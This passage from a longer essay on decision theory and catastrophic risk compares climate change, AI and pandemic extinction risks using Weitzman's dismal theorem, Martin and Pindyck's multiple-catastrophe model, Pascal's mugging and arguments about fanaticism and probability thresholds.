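The answer also depends heavily on how bad the collapse would be. With η at 2, a 1% chance of losing 99% of consumption is as bad as a sure loss of 50%. The equivalent sure loss rises to 91% if the collapse would destroy 99.9%, and to 99% if it would destroy 99.99%. This is because the expected harm is 0.01 × (1/C − 1), where C is the share of consumption that remains, and 1/C grows without limit as C approaches zero. With logarithmic utility the harm also has no limit, but it grows so slowly that the 1% risk is worse than the sure 5% loss only if the collapse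 would destroy more than 99.4% of consumption. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 99% collapse from a 99.9% one, yet with η at 2 that difference matters more than anything else in the calculation.

The same formula can make the steady loss look worse. If the 5% is an average, with a tenth of the population losing half of its consumption and everyone else losing nothing, the harm with η at 2 is 0.1 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 0.1, slightly more than the harm from the rare collapse. Anyone who uses high risk aversion to argue for preventing catastrophes therefore also has to give extra weight to the poor farmers who bear much of the damage from warming.

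### Expected deaths among people now alive

The formula breaks down for extinction, because consumption falls to zero and 1/C becomes infinite. Counting deaths avoids this problem, but it requires a range of probabilities for each threat, and the ranges used here are assumptions.

For AI and engineered pandemics, the low figure is the superforecasters' median from 2022 and the high figure is the median from the 2008 Oxford conference. For extinction from warming, the low figure is Halstead's one in 100,000 and the high figure is Ord's one in 1,000, although Ord's also covers permanent collapse. For the ordinary effects of warming, the low figure extends the World Health Organization's 250,000 deaths a year to 2100, and the high figure is Bressler's 83 million, which assumes more warming than UNEP now expects. Because the average person has about 40 years left to live, the calculation assumes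 that half of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive when a catastrophe struck, and that half of the people warming kills by 2100 have already been born.

| Threat up to 2100 | Assumed range | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, hunger and disease from warming | 18.5–83 million deaths in all | 9–42 million |
| Extinction caused by warming | 0.001–0.1% | 41,000–4 million |
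| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38–5% | 16–205 million |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pandemic | 0.01–2% | 0.4–82 million |

The ranges overlap, since the low estimate of deaths from AI is below the high estimate for warming. At the high end, AI kills about five times as many people as warming does. Counting years of life lost would favour preventing extinction, because heat mostly kills old people. If each victim of warming lost ten years and each victim of extinction lost forty, the ratio of AI's figures to those for warming would be four times as large. But the table leaves out injury, hunger and lost homes, which are a large part of the harm from warming.

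Deaths and lost consumption can also be measured on one scale. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck do this using evidence on what people pay to avoid dangers. They value a life at six times what a person consumes in a lifetime, and find that a given chance of death is at least as bad as losing five times that percentage of consumption. A 1% chance that everyone dies would then be at least as bad, for the people alive at the time, as a certain and permanent 5% loss of consumption. On this measure, the two sides of the opening comparison are nearly equal when the catastrophe is extinction, even without counting future generations.

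### The dismal theorem

These comparisons take the 1% as given. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when people have to estimate the probabilities of extreme outcomes from limited evidence. He named his answer the dismal theorem, and it has three steps.

The first is that uncertainty about a probability distribution makes its tail fatter, so extreme outcomes become more likely. Suppose scientists expect 3°C of warming, and the possible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of exceeding 8°C is about one in 3.5 million. If they think there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is really 3°C, that figure rises to about one in 210, and nearly all of it comes from the wider curve.

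Weitzman applies this to the logarithm of future consumption, which severe warming would lower. If its standard deviation is unknown and people learn about it from a finite number of observations, the bell curve turns into a distribution called Student's t. The probability of a fall of size x then shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/x^(n+k),

where n is the number of observations and k measures how much people knew beforehand. A bell curve's tail shrinks far faster than any such power of x.

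If the logarithm of consumption falls by x, an extra unit of consumption becomes e^(ηx) times as valuable. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, a fall of 20 is about a thousand times less likely than a fall of 10, since 2^10 is 1,024, but it makes an extra unit e^20, or about 485 million, times more valuable. The product of probability and value therefore grows as the falls get larger, and adding it up over all possible falls gives infinity. More observations would make the tail shrink faster, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite for any finite number of observations.

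The expected value of one extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman does not recommend that. Finally, he sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and chooses that level according to how much people value survival, which he measures with a number λ. If λ is 100, a person would want about 1% more consumption in return for accepting an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is close to what studies of individual behaviour suggest. He thinks λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, or of life on Earth, but nobody knows how high.

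With the floor in place the result is finite, and it depends on λ. When η is 2, the share of consumption that people should give up to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe is

pλ ÷ (1 + pλ).

Weitzman leaves out discounting and takes λ = 1,000 and p = 0.005, which gives a share of 5/6, or about 83%. The share drops to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. The theorem is that the expected value of extra consumption grows without limit as λ increases.

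### How hot it might get

Weitzman illustrated the theorem with temperature odds that are now out of date. He averaged 22 studies cited in the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of causing more than 7°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for gases that warming might release from soils and the seabed, which raised his estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

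Recent estimates of the chance of extreme warming are lower than Weitzman's. In 2021 the IPCC judged it at least 90% likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman gave the same chance to more than 7°C, before allowing for released gases. For 2100, the chance of exceeding 6°C is one in 15,000 under one of the two curves that fit UNEP's projection and one in 4.5 million under the other. Temperatures could keep rising after 2100, so the eventual odds are higher.

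The gap between those two curves illustrates the problem that worried Weitzman. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. For more than 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gave 1.4% and the thin-tailed one about seven in ten million, a 20,000-fold difference. These odds are historical too, but the curves differed because scientists had plenty of evidence about the middle of the range and very little about the extremes, and that is still true.

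A fat tail of high temperatures has little effect on policy unless the economic model treats those temperatures as disastrous. In the version of DICE that Weitzman examined, warming of 10°C lowers output by 19%. If that happened after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times richer. Weitzman found this implausible, given the deadly humid heat that such warming could bring, though he acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such temperatures.

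### Nordhaus's asteroid

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many situations do not meet. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses an example to show how strange one of these conditions is, namely that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a killer asteroid will hit the Earth, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this condition, the world should pay the $10 trillion whether the chance is one in ten billion or 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks that societies do, and should, tolerate a tiny risk of disaster when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

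He made several further objections:

- Temperature has an upper limit. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he calculated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause no more than about 12°C of warming.
- Weitzman should not have averaged the extreme estimates of 22 studies. If the studies are partly independent, combining their evidence gives a narrower range than the average study does.
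- The theorem leaves out policy. If nobody could do anything about the very worst asteroids, those asteroids would have no bearing on what to do, however bad they were.
- Economic history does not have fat enough tails. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in about 1% of cases, but the worst falls were rare enough that, in his simplified model, the expected value of extra consumption becomes infinite only if η is 4 or more.

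The historical evidence is weaker than the rest. Nordhaus considers an η of 4 higher than economists normally observe, but Pindyck reports a range that goes up to 4. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's own data have a fatter tail, and the threshold drops to about 3.4. A country in crisis can also trade with unaffected countries and get aid from them, but nobody could help after a global collapse.

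Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first version. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting the harm of low consumption, cutting off the tail or assuming more prior knowledge. But each method leaves a very large number that depends on where they set the limit, and they have no good way to choose that limit. Assuming a maximum temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because the harm from a given temperature is even less certain than the temperature itself.

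Weitzman replied that averaging the 22 studies is reasonable because most climate scientists regard them as different models. Even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of extreme warming from 5% to 2%, Weitzman would still find a 2% chance disturbing. Nordhaus had also suggested that people could change course if warming turned out to be dangerous. Weitzman doubted that they would find out in time, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the world escaped nuclear war but had been right to worry about it.

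The asteroid example is a strong argument against infinite harm, and Weitzman largely accepts it. His reply is convincing on the narrower question of whether a limit makes the calculation reliable. Pindyck agrees that zero consumption can't be infinitely bad, and his own model shows how much depends on the limit. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. He assumes severe damage, with consumption down by 91% at 10°C, and supposes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these expected values, where 1 is the value in a world without warming:

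| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed curve gives a stronger reason to cut emissions, because it puts more probability on moderately high temperatures. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat matters less than the whole range of outcomes and the harm each would do. He also thinks that if there is a significant chance of a nearly existential disaster and people can reduce it, they should act without a long debate about tails.

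### The same argument for climate and technology

Weitzman's argument for cutting emissions has the same structure as Bostrom's argument for preventing technological catastrophes. Both men multiply a small, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, and neither treats the probability as zero just because nobody can measure it. But Bostrom finds the enormous loss by counting the lives of future generations, while Weitzman can start from people's wish to survive, so his argument doesn't need the total view.

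Someone who accepts this reasoning for AI therefore can't dismiss extreme warming just because it is unlikely. With λ at 1,000, removing Ord's one-in-1,000 existential risk from climate change would be worth half of the world's consumption. Even Halstead's estimate of one in 100,000 for direct extinction would justify giving up 1%, which is over a trillion dollars a year. But the formula would justify giving up more for AI, with 79% for the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% and 99% for Ord's 10%.

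Counting future generations pushes the share of consumption worth giving up towards 100% for every risk. Raising λ from 100 by a factor of 1.2 million, to allow for Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, would justify giving up 99.9% of consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. The calculation then no longer helps anyone choose between threats, so the choice has to depend on how likely each catastrophe is and how far people can reduce it.

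Wagner and Weitzman (2015) try to choose between threats in their book *Climate Shock*. They compare climate change with asteroids, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, pandemics, robots and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into strange matter. They put climate change first, saying that perhaps no other problem has such a high product of probability and harm. They give three reasons:

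- Catastrophe is relatively likely. They put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%, a 2015 figure that looks too high on current evidence.
- The gap between what governments do and what they need to do is enormous. By contrast, the United States already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on security, and developing and testing a way to deflect asteroids would cost only $2–3 billion.
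- It has happened before. The last time the air held as much carbon dioxide as today, over three million years ago, the sea was up to 20 metres higher.

Wagner and Weitzman rank robots near the bottom, together with strangelets. They say that a robot takeover has never happened and that its probability must be very, very small. This is hard to reconcile with the dismal theorem, which treats a lack of experience as a reason to take extreme outcomes more seriously. Weitzman had earlier listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, but he gave reasons for a low ranking only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. He estimated that a large asteroid impact was about 10,000 times less likely than 20°C of warming, to which he gave a 1% chance.

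Wagner and Weitzman also treat biotechnology narrowly. They mainly consider crops whose modified genes might escape into the wild, and they reason that natural selection has already tried most harmful combinations. That reasoning gives little comfort about a pathogen designed to kill people. They make a reasonable case that climate change deserved more attention than asteroids and modified crops in 2015, but their ranking is much less useful for judging engineered pandemics and almost no use for judging the AI systems that companies have built since.

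### When several catastrophes threaten at once

If each of several threats justifies a large sacrifice, the sacrifices can add up to more than people have. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each worth 10% of GDP to prevent if it were the only one. Preventing all twelve would cost 120% of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck show that the problem starts much sooner. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. People care equally about consumption now and at that date, and η is 2, so their welfare is

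−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later).

If they prevent neither disaster, consumption falls from 1 to a quarter, and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Preventing one at no cost would raise it to −(1 + 2) = −3. To find what this is worth, suppose people give up a share w of their consumption at both dates. Welfare becomes −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. Preventing either disaster is therefore worth 40% of consumption. Suppose it actually costs 35%:

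| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project looks worthwhile on its own, and doing both is better than doing neither, but doing only one is best. After paying to prevent the first disaster, people are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They also have less to fear later, so the second project brings less benefit. It is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

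The second disaster also makes it more valuable to prevent the first. If only one disaster threatened, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption instead of 40%, because people would be richer at the later date. A society that faces other dangers therefore has more reason to prevent each one, but it can't afford to prevent as many. Martin and Pindyck also show that dealing with the most serious threat first can be a mistake. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the best plan is to prevent the two lesser ones and not the worst.

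They then apply a fuller version of the model to seven threats. Each can strike repeatedly, and the costs are permanent shares of consumption. The inputs are rough. For a pandemic, for example, they assume that 3.5% of people die and convert this to a 17.5% loss of consumption.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Average loss | Cost of prevention | Prevent if η = 2? | Prevent if η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
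| Major pandemic | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | No | No |

With either value of η, preventing any one of the seven catastrophes alone is worth more than it costs. But if η is 2, it is best to prevent five and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If η is 4, preventing a climate catastrophe is worth 18% of consumption instead of 4.8%, and the best set to prevent includes it but no longer includes bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe is rare but very damaging in this model, so the value of preventing it rises most with higher risk aversion, as it did for the collapse in the opening comparison.

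Higher risk aversion also makes the costs of prevention reduce welfare more, so fewer catastrophes are worth preventing. With η at 1, the projects don't affect each other, and people should prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost. As η becomes very large, it is eventually best to prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck find that preventing all seven is best only if impatience and risk aversion are both low.

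Martin and Pindyck's formula only narrowly excludes climate change. With η at 2, preventing a climate catastrophe would qualify if it cost less than about 3.4% of consumption instead of 4%, or if its yearly chance were 0.48% instead of 0.4%. Neither input is nearly that precise. Martin and Pindyck got the 4% by doubling a middle estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. They derived the yearly chance from an assumed 20% probability of catastrophe within 50 or 60 years. They describe their inputs as speculative and largely illustrative.

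Two features of the model limit its use for assessing existential risk. Its seven threats do not include AI, and Martin and Pindyck mention nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology but leave them out. They also assume that consumption always recovers enough to keep growing after a catastrophe, and that extreme losses are rare enough for expected welfare to stay finite. Extinction would violate the first assumption, and Weitzman's theorem is about cases where the second fails.

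Projects also conflict seriously only when they are expensive. If η is 2, spending 4% of consumption on climate policy makes each remaining pound about 9% more valuable, which slightly raises the standard any other project has to meet. Shulman and Thornley's package of protections would cost only about 0.1% of American output a year. On their more favourable assumptions, its benefits exceed its costs by so much that a 9% rise in the value of money would make almost no difference to the case for it.

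## Whether very small chances of vast losses should decide

Someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value is easy to cheat, because a thief only has to promise a large enough reward. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows this with a dialogue based on an idea by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger then suggests returning 2,000 times the money, but Pascal finds that even harder to believe.

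The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values every extra day equally, without limit. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is

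10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

One reply is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promises grow. This protects him only if the probability he gives to the promise being kept falls at least as fast as the prize rises. If the mugger promised 10^30 days instead of 10^18, Pascal would have to find him at least a trillion times less believable, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that.

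Bostrom's 2013 argument has the same structure. Its most extreme example combines a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives with a 10^-20 cut in risk, for a combined probability of 10^-22. That is a million times smaller than the chance Pascal gives the mugger. The more modest example, a cut of 10^-8 with 10^16 lives at stake, uses a chance 100 million times larger than Pascal's. Bostrom concedes in a note that "extremely small chances" raise "important unresolved issues", but he doesn't try to settle them there. *Pascal's mugging* ends with Pascal handing over his wallet and doesn't settle them either.

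In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a pub. The argument doesn't depend on magic, only on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

### A chain of gambles

Refusing to let tiny chances decide also has a price, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show with a story about the devil. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that promises ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers another swap on the same terms, with ten times as many years and a chance 0.1% lower, and keeps going:

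| Trades accepted | Years promised | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 18,412 | 10^18,412 | One in 100 million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 10^-21 |

Every trade looks excellent, yet someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways out:

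- Accept the whole chain. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse one of the trades. At some point, no prize, however large, would then make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This breaks transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

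Few people want to give up transitivity. Without it, someone could accept every trade and then pay to swap the last ticket for the first. They would then have their original ticket and less money, and the devil could offer the same trades again.

Timidity is easiest to defend if value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe about saving lives. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10% chance of working and would save 1,000 people. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, but one time in a hundred when it works, it saves only 999. A second redesign would save 100,000, or 998 in the unlucky case. After 1,000 such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and in the unlucky case it saves nobody. Each change seems clearly worthwhile, but someone who thinks nothing could make up for the fall from 10%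 to 9.9% has to reject at least one of them.

Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic has to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Such a person might neglect both climate change and AI to pursue a tiny chance of eternal life for everyone. Even people who merely suspect that fanaticism is correct may end up making fanatical choices, because a little confidence in it is enough if they weigh competing moral theories by expected value.

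### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts every step in the chain. His main example is a donor with $2,000, who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson's first reaction is that the donor should buy the nets, but he thinks such reactions are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. These studies show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that someone who fully understood 10^-100 would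 be wrong to buy the nets.

His positive arguments are stronger. Suppose that someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. If they would take such a chance over saving one person for certain, then multiplying the sure benefit by 1,000 has changed their mind, even though multiplying the prize by 1,000 as well would restore the original proportions. But if they would turn the chance down for any sure benefit, however small, they must prefer curing one headache to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, a tiny increase in probability would then have to matter more than any prize.

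A ceiling on value also makes present choices depend on the distant past. The good a rescue adds would depend on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and therefore on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. A charity might have to study Egyptology before choosing between two rescue plans, even though neither plan could affect the ancient Egyptians. Wilkinson argues that people who avoid fanaticism in other ways face a similar problem. They may have to decline to rank two options even when they already know how they would rank them after learning more about the past.

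Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this last argument or by a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. The general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. A defender can limit the principles to simpler gambles, but then they look less like basic rules of rational choice.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, offers an argument that depends less on intuitions about prizes. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A captain can certainly reach the small island, but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each of the five people a 1/5 chance of survival, or 20%. Heading for the large one gives each of them

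1/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 ≈ 27%,

so all five have reason to want the captain to try for the large island. If it doesn't matter who in particular survives, finding out where each person is shouldn't change which choice is better. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching it, the large island is the better choice whenever

p × m > n.

However small p is, a large enough m satisfies this. Even people who ignore tiny chances in their own lives would usually prefer a slightly better chance of survival, other things being equal. But Kowalczyk's argument is about people who will die unless someone rescues them. Most of Bostrom's 10^16 people would never exist if humanity died out, so someone with a person-affecting view could send the captain to the large island and still reject Bostrom's calculation.

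Kowalczyk also explains why a sensible person might hesitate even if fanaticism is true. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, but that this estimate could be too high or too low by one in 100 quadrillion. The donation then saves between 0.25 and 2.25 lives in expectation, so it may be worse than saving one life for certain. This doesn't refute the calculation, since symmetrical errors leave the average at 1.25, but the donor can't be confident in the result. Someone who hopes to cut existential risk by 10^-8 could similarly be wrong about the size of the effect, or even its direction.

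### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man of his time would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, sets his threshold at about one in 2,000 trillion (5 × 10^-16). Even with a threshold that low, Pascal could dismiss the mugger's offer in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" and keep his wallet.

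Monton's main reason is that people live only once. Gambles with a high expected value turn out well on average over enough attempts, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to come up. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people make decisions that affect the world, and their gambles can average out even if one person's can't. His reply is convincing for separate gambles, such as funding many unlikely medical cures, but weaker for extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent it is betting on the same event, humanity's survival.

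A threshold needs a rule about what counts as one outcome. A 1% chance of extinction this century is well above Buffon's threshold, but spread evenly over the century's 876,600 hours, it comes to about one in 88 million for each hour. Someone who counted extinction in each hour as a separate outcome could ignore the whole danger.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this, though they don't endorse it. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that such rules don't undermine longtermism. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction and a flourishing one better, so if both are reasonably likely, extinction stays in the calculation. The rule might still exclude the best futures, such as those with vast numbers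 of digital minds, and so remove most of Bostrom's 10^52 lives.

The threshold also gives too much weight to tiny changes in probability that cross it. Someone who follows Buffon's rule would treat a lottery ticket with a one in 10,001 chance of winning £10 million as worthless. A ticket with a one in 10,000 chance of winning the same prize is just likely enough to count, and its expected value is £1,000. They should therefore pay almost £1,000 to swap the first ticket for the second, although the extra chance of winning is only about one in 100 million, worth ten pence.

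### Total risk and one person's effect

Two different complaints are easy to confuse. Someone might think that an existential catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about. Or they might accept that it is fairly likely, but think that their own donation changes its probability too little to matter. A *Summary* of Kosonen's work treats these as separate arguments against longtermism. Pascal's mugger is vulnerable to both, since the chance of any reward is minute whatever Pascal does. Existential risk is different:

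| Case | Chance of the event | Change one decision makes |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger keeps his promise | 10^-16 | 10^-16 |
| A donor cuts AI risk | 0.38–10% | 10^-8, for example |
| The United States funds Shulman and Thornley's package | 1.85% per decade | At least 0.1 percentage points |

A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes excludes the mugger's case but not the donor's, because neither survival nor extinction is unlikely on these estimates. To exclude the donor's case, the rule has to ignore small *changes* in probability, and then it fails when many people act. Suppose a million donors could each cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8. Each cut is far below Buffon's threshold, so if all the donors follow the rule, nobody gives. Together they could have cut the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 82 million lives even counting only people alive today.

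A rule of ignoring very small probabilities would also excuse small emissions. Daniel Bressler's estimates imply about one extra death by 2100 for every 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Someone who ignored any chance of causing a death below one in 10,000 could emit 0.4 tonnes at a time, as often as they liked, without ever taking the resulting deaths into account.

The EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting, which few people regard as a mugging. The probabilities are also similar. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average voter in the 2008 American presidential election had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding it, or 1.7 × 10^-8. But voters know that the election will happen and roughly how one extra vote affects it, while a donor who puts the chance of making a difference at 10^-8 is usually guessing.

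Pruss (2022) suggests applying thresholds to policies instead of single acts. Someone who is repeatedly offered the same slim chance of a huge benefit should consider the effect of always accepting it. This works well for one person over a lifetime, but applying it to strangers requires deciding who shares a policy. With Buffon's threshold of 10^-4, a donor who cuts the risk by 10^-8 should ignore that effect if the policy covers 9,000 such donors but count it if the policy covers 11,000.

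### Aversion to risk and the chance of a terrible future

Besides being averse to risk over consumption, a person can dislike risk in the amount of well-being itself, and prefer saving ten lives for certain to an even chance of saving nine or eleven. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble has a worse outcome L and a better outcome H, and p is the probability of H, the gamble is worth

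L + r(p) × (H − L),

where the function r shrinks the weight given to the better outcome. With r(p) = p², the gamble on nine or eleven lives is worth 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, which is less than ten.

Under this rule, Pascal keeps his wallet when the mugger promises him 10^18 days, because a chance of 10^-16 gets a weight of only 10^-32, which makes the promise worth almost nothing. The mugger can still get the wallet by promising more than 10^32 days. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory doesn't avoid fanaticism unless value has a ceiling.

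A small cut in the risk of extinction fares much better than the mugger's promise. Suppose that humanity has a five in six chance of survival and that every surviving future would be good. Raising that chance by 10^-8 raises its weight by

2 × 5/6 × 10^-8 ≈ 1.7 × 10^-8,

so a risk-averse person values the cut about two-thirds more than someone who simply maximises expected value. Extinction is the bad outcome here, and risk aversion gives extra weight to avoiding it.

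The result can reverse if some surviving futures would be worse than extinction, for instance under a permanent regime that tortured most of its subjects. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that a risk-averse utilitarian might then have to favour hastening human extinction, because extinction would rule out the worst futures. Suppose that survival leads to a good future 95% of the time and a terrible one 5% of the time. Give the good future a value of 1, extinction 0 and the terrible future −k. In expected value, survival beats extinction as long as k is below 19. With r(p) = p², certain survival is worth

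−k + 0.95² × (1 + k),

which is negative once k exceeds about 9.3. If the terrible future were 12 times as bad as the good one is good, maximising expected value would favour survival and the risk-averse rule would favour extinction.

In this example, risk aversion makes less difference to someone who can change the odds only slightly. If humanity starts with a one in six chance of extinction, a small cut in that risk becomes undesirable when k exceeds about 16, not far below the threshold of 19 under expected value. Pettigrew's conclusion also depends on judging actions only by the well-being that results. Someone who thinks that killing people violates their rights can reject the conclusion, and someone who fears terrible futures can try to prevent them instead of ending humanity.

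### When the case depends on tiny probabilities

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks whether the argument for reducing existential risk needs probabilities as small as the mugger's. He generally chooses assumptions that count against longtermism. The alternative to preventing extinction is again 10,000 years of healthy life, which a million dollars buys through vitamin supplements that save about 333 lives. The same money would pay ten people to work on existential risk for a year, which is two trillionths of all the work that humanity will do in the next thousand years. Tarsney supposes that this lowers the risk by 2 × 10^-14, which implies that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a millennium, could lower it by one percentage point.

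If people never leave the Earth and the population stays at 8.2 billion, a cut of that size is worth 10,000 years of healthy life only if humanity would otherwise last about

10,000 ÷ (2 × 10^-14 × 8.2 × 10^9) ≈ 61 million years.

If people spread through space and the later risk of extinction is low, cutting extinction risk now can be worth far more. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

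For someone who expects a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the million dollars buys about a month of healthy life in expectation if people stay on Earth. If this person also sees a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will become safe and reach Bostrom's 10^52 lives, the expected gain rises to 2 × 10^32 lives. But all of that gain depends on a combined probability of 2 × 10^-20, which is 5,000 times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

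A different estimate of what the money achieves would remove this dependence. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's suggestion that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by a percentage point. A million dollars would then lower it by 10^-7 and save an expected 820 people alive today. At Tarsney's rate of 30 years per life, that is about 25,000 years of healthy life, more than the supplements buy, even without counting future generations. The two estimates of what a million dollars achieves differ by a factor of five million.

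### Climate benefit or lower existential risk

Suppose a climate project would save 1,000 lives for certain, and the same money could instead lower existential risk by 10^-8 from a starting level of one in six. Suppose also, unless a rule specifies otherwise, that avoiding an existential catastrophe is worth 10^16 future lives and that the climate project does not affect existential risk.

| Rule | Better option | What would reverse the ranking |
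|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Lower existential risk | Fewer than 100 billion expected future lives |
| Maximise expected value for people alive now | Climate project | A cut in risk larger than about 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| Cap the value of the future at 10 billion lives | Climate project | A cap above 100 billion lives |
| Ignore outcomes less likely than one in 10,000 | Lower existential risk | A total risk below one in 10,000 |
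| Ignore changes in probability smaller than one in 10,000 | Climate project | Counting 10,000 such donors together |
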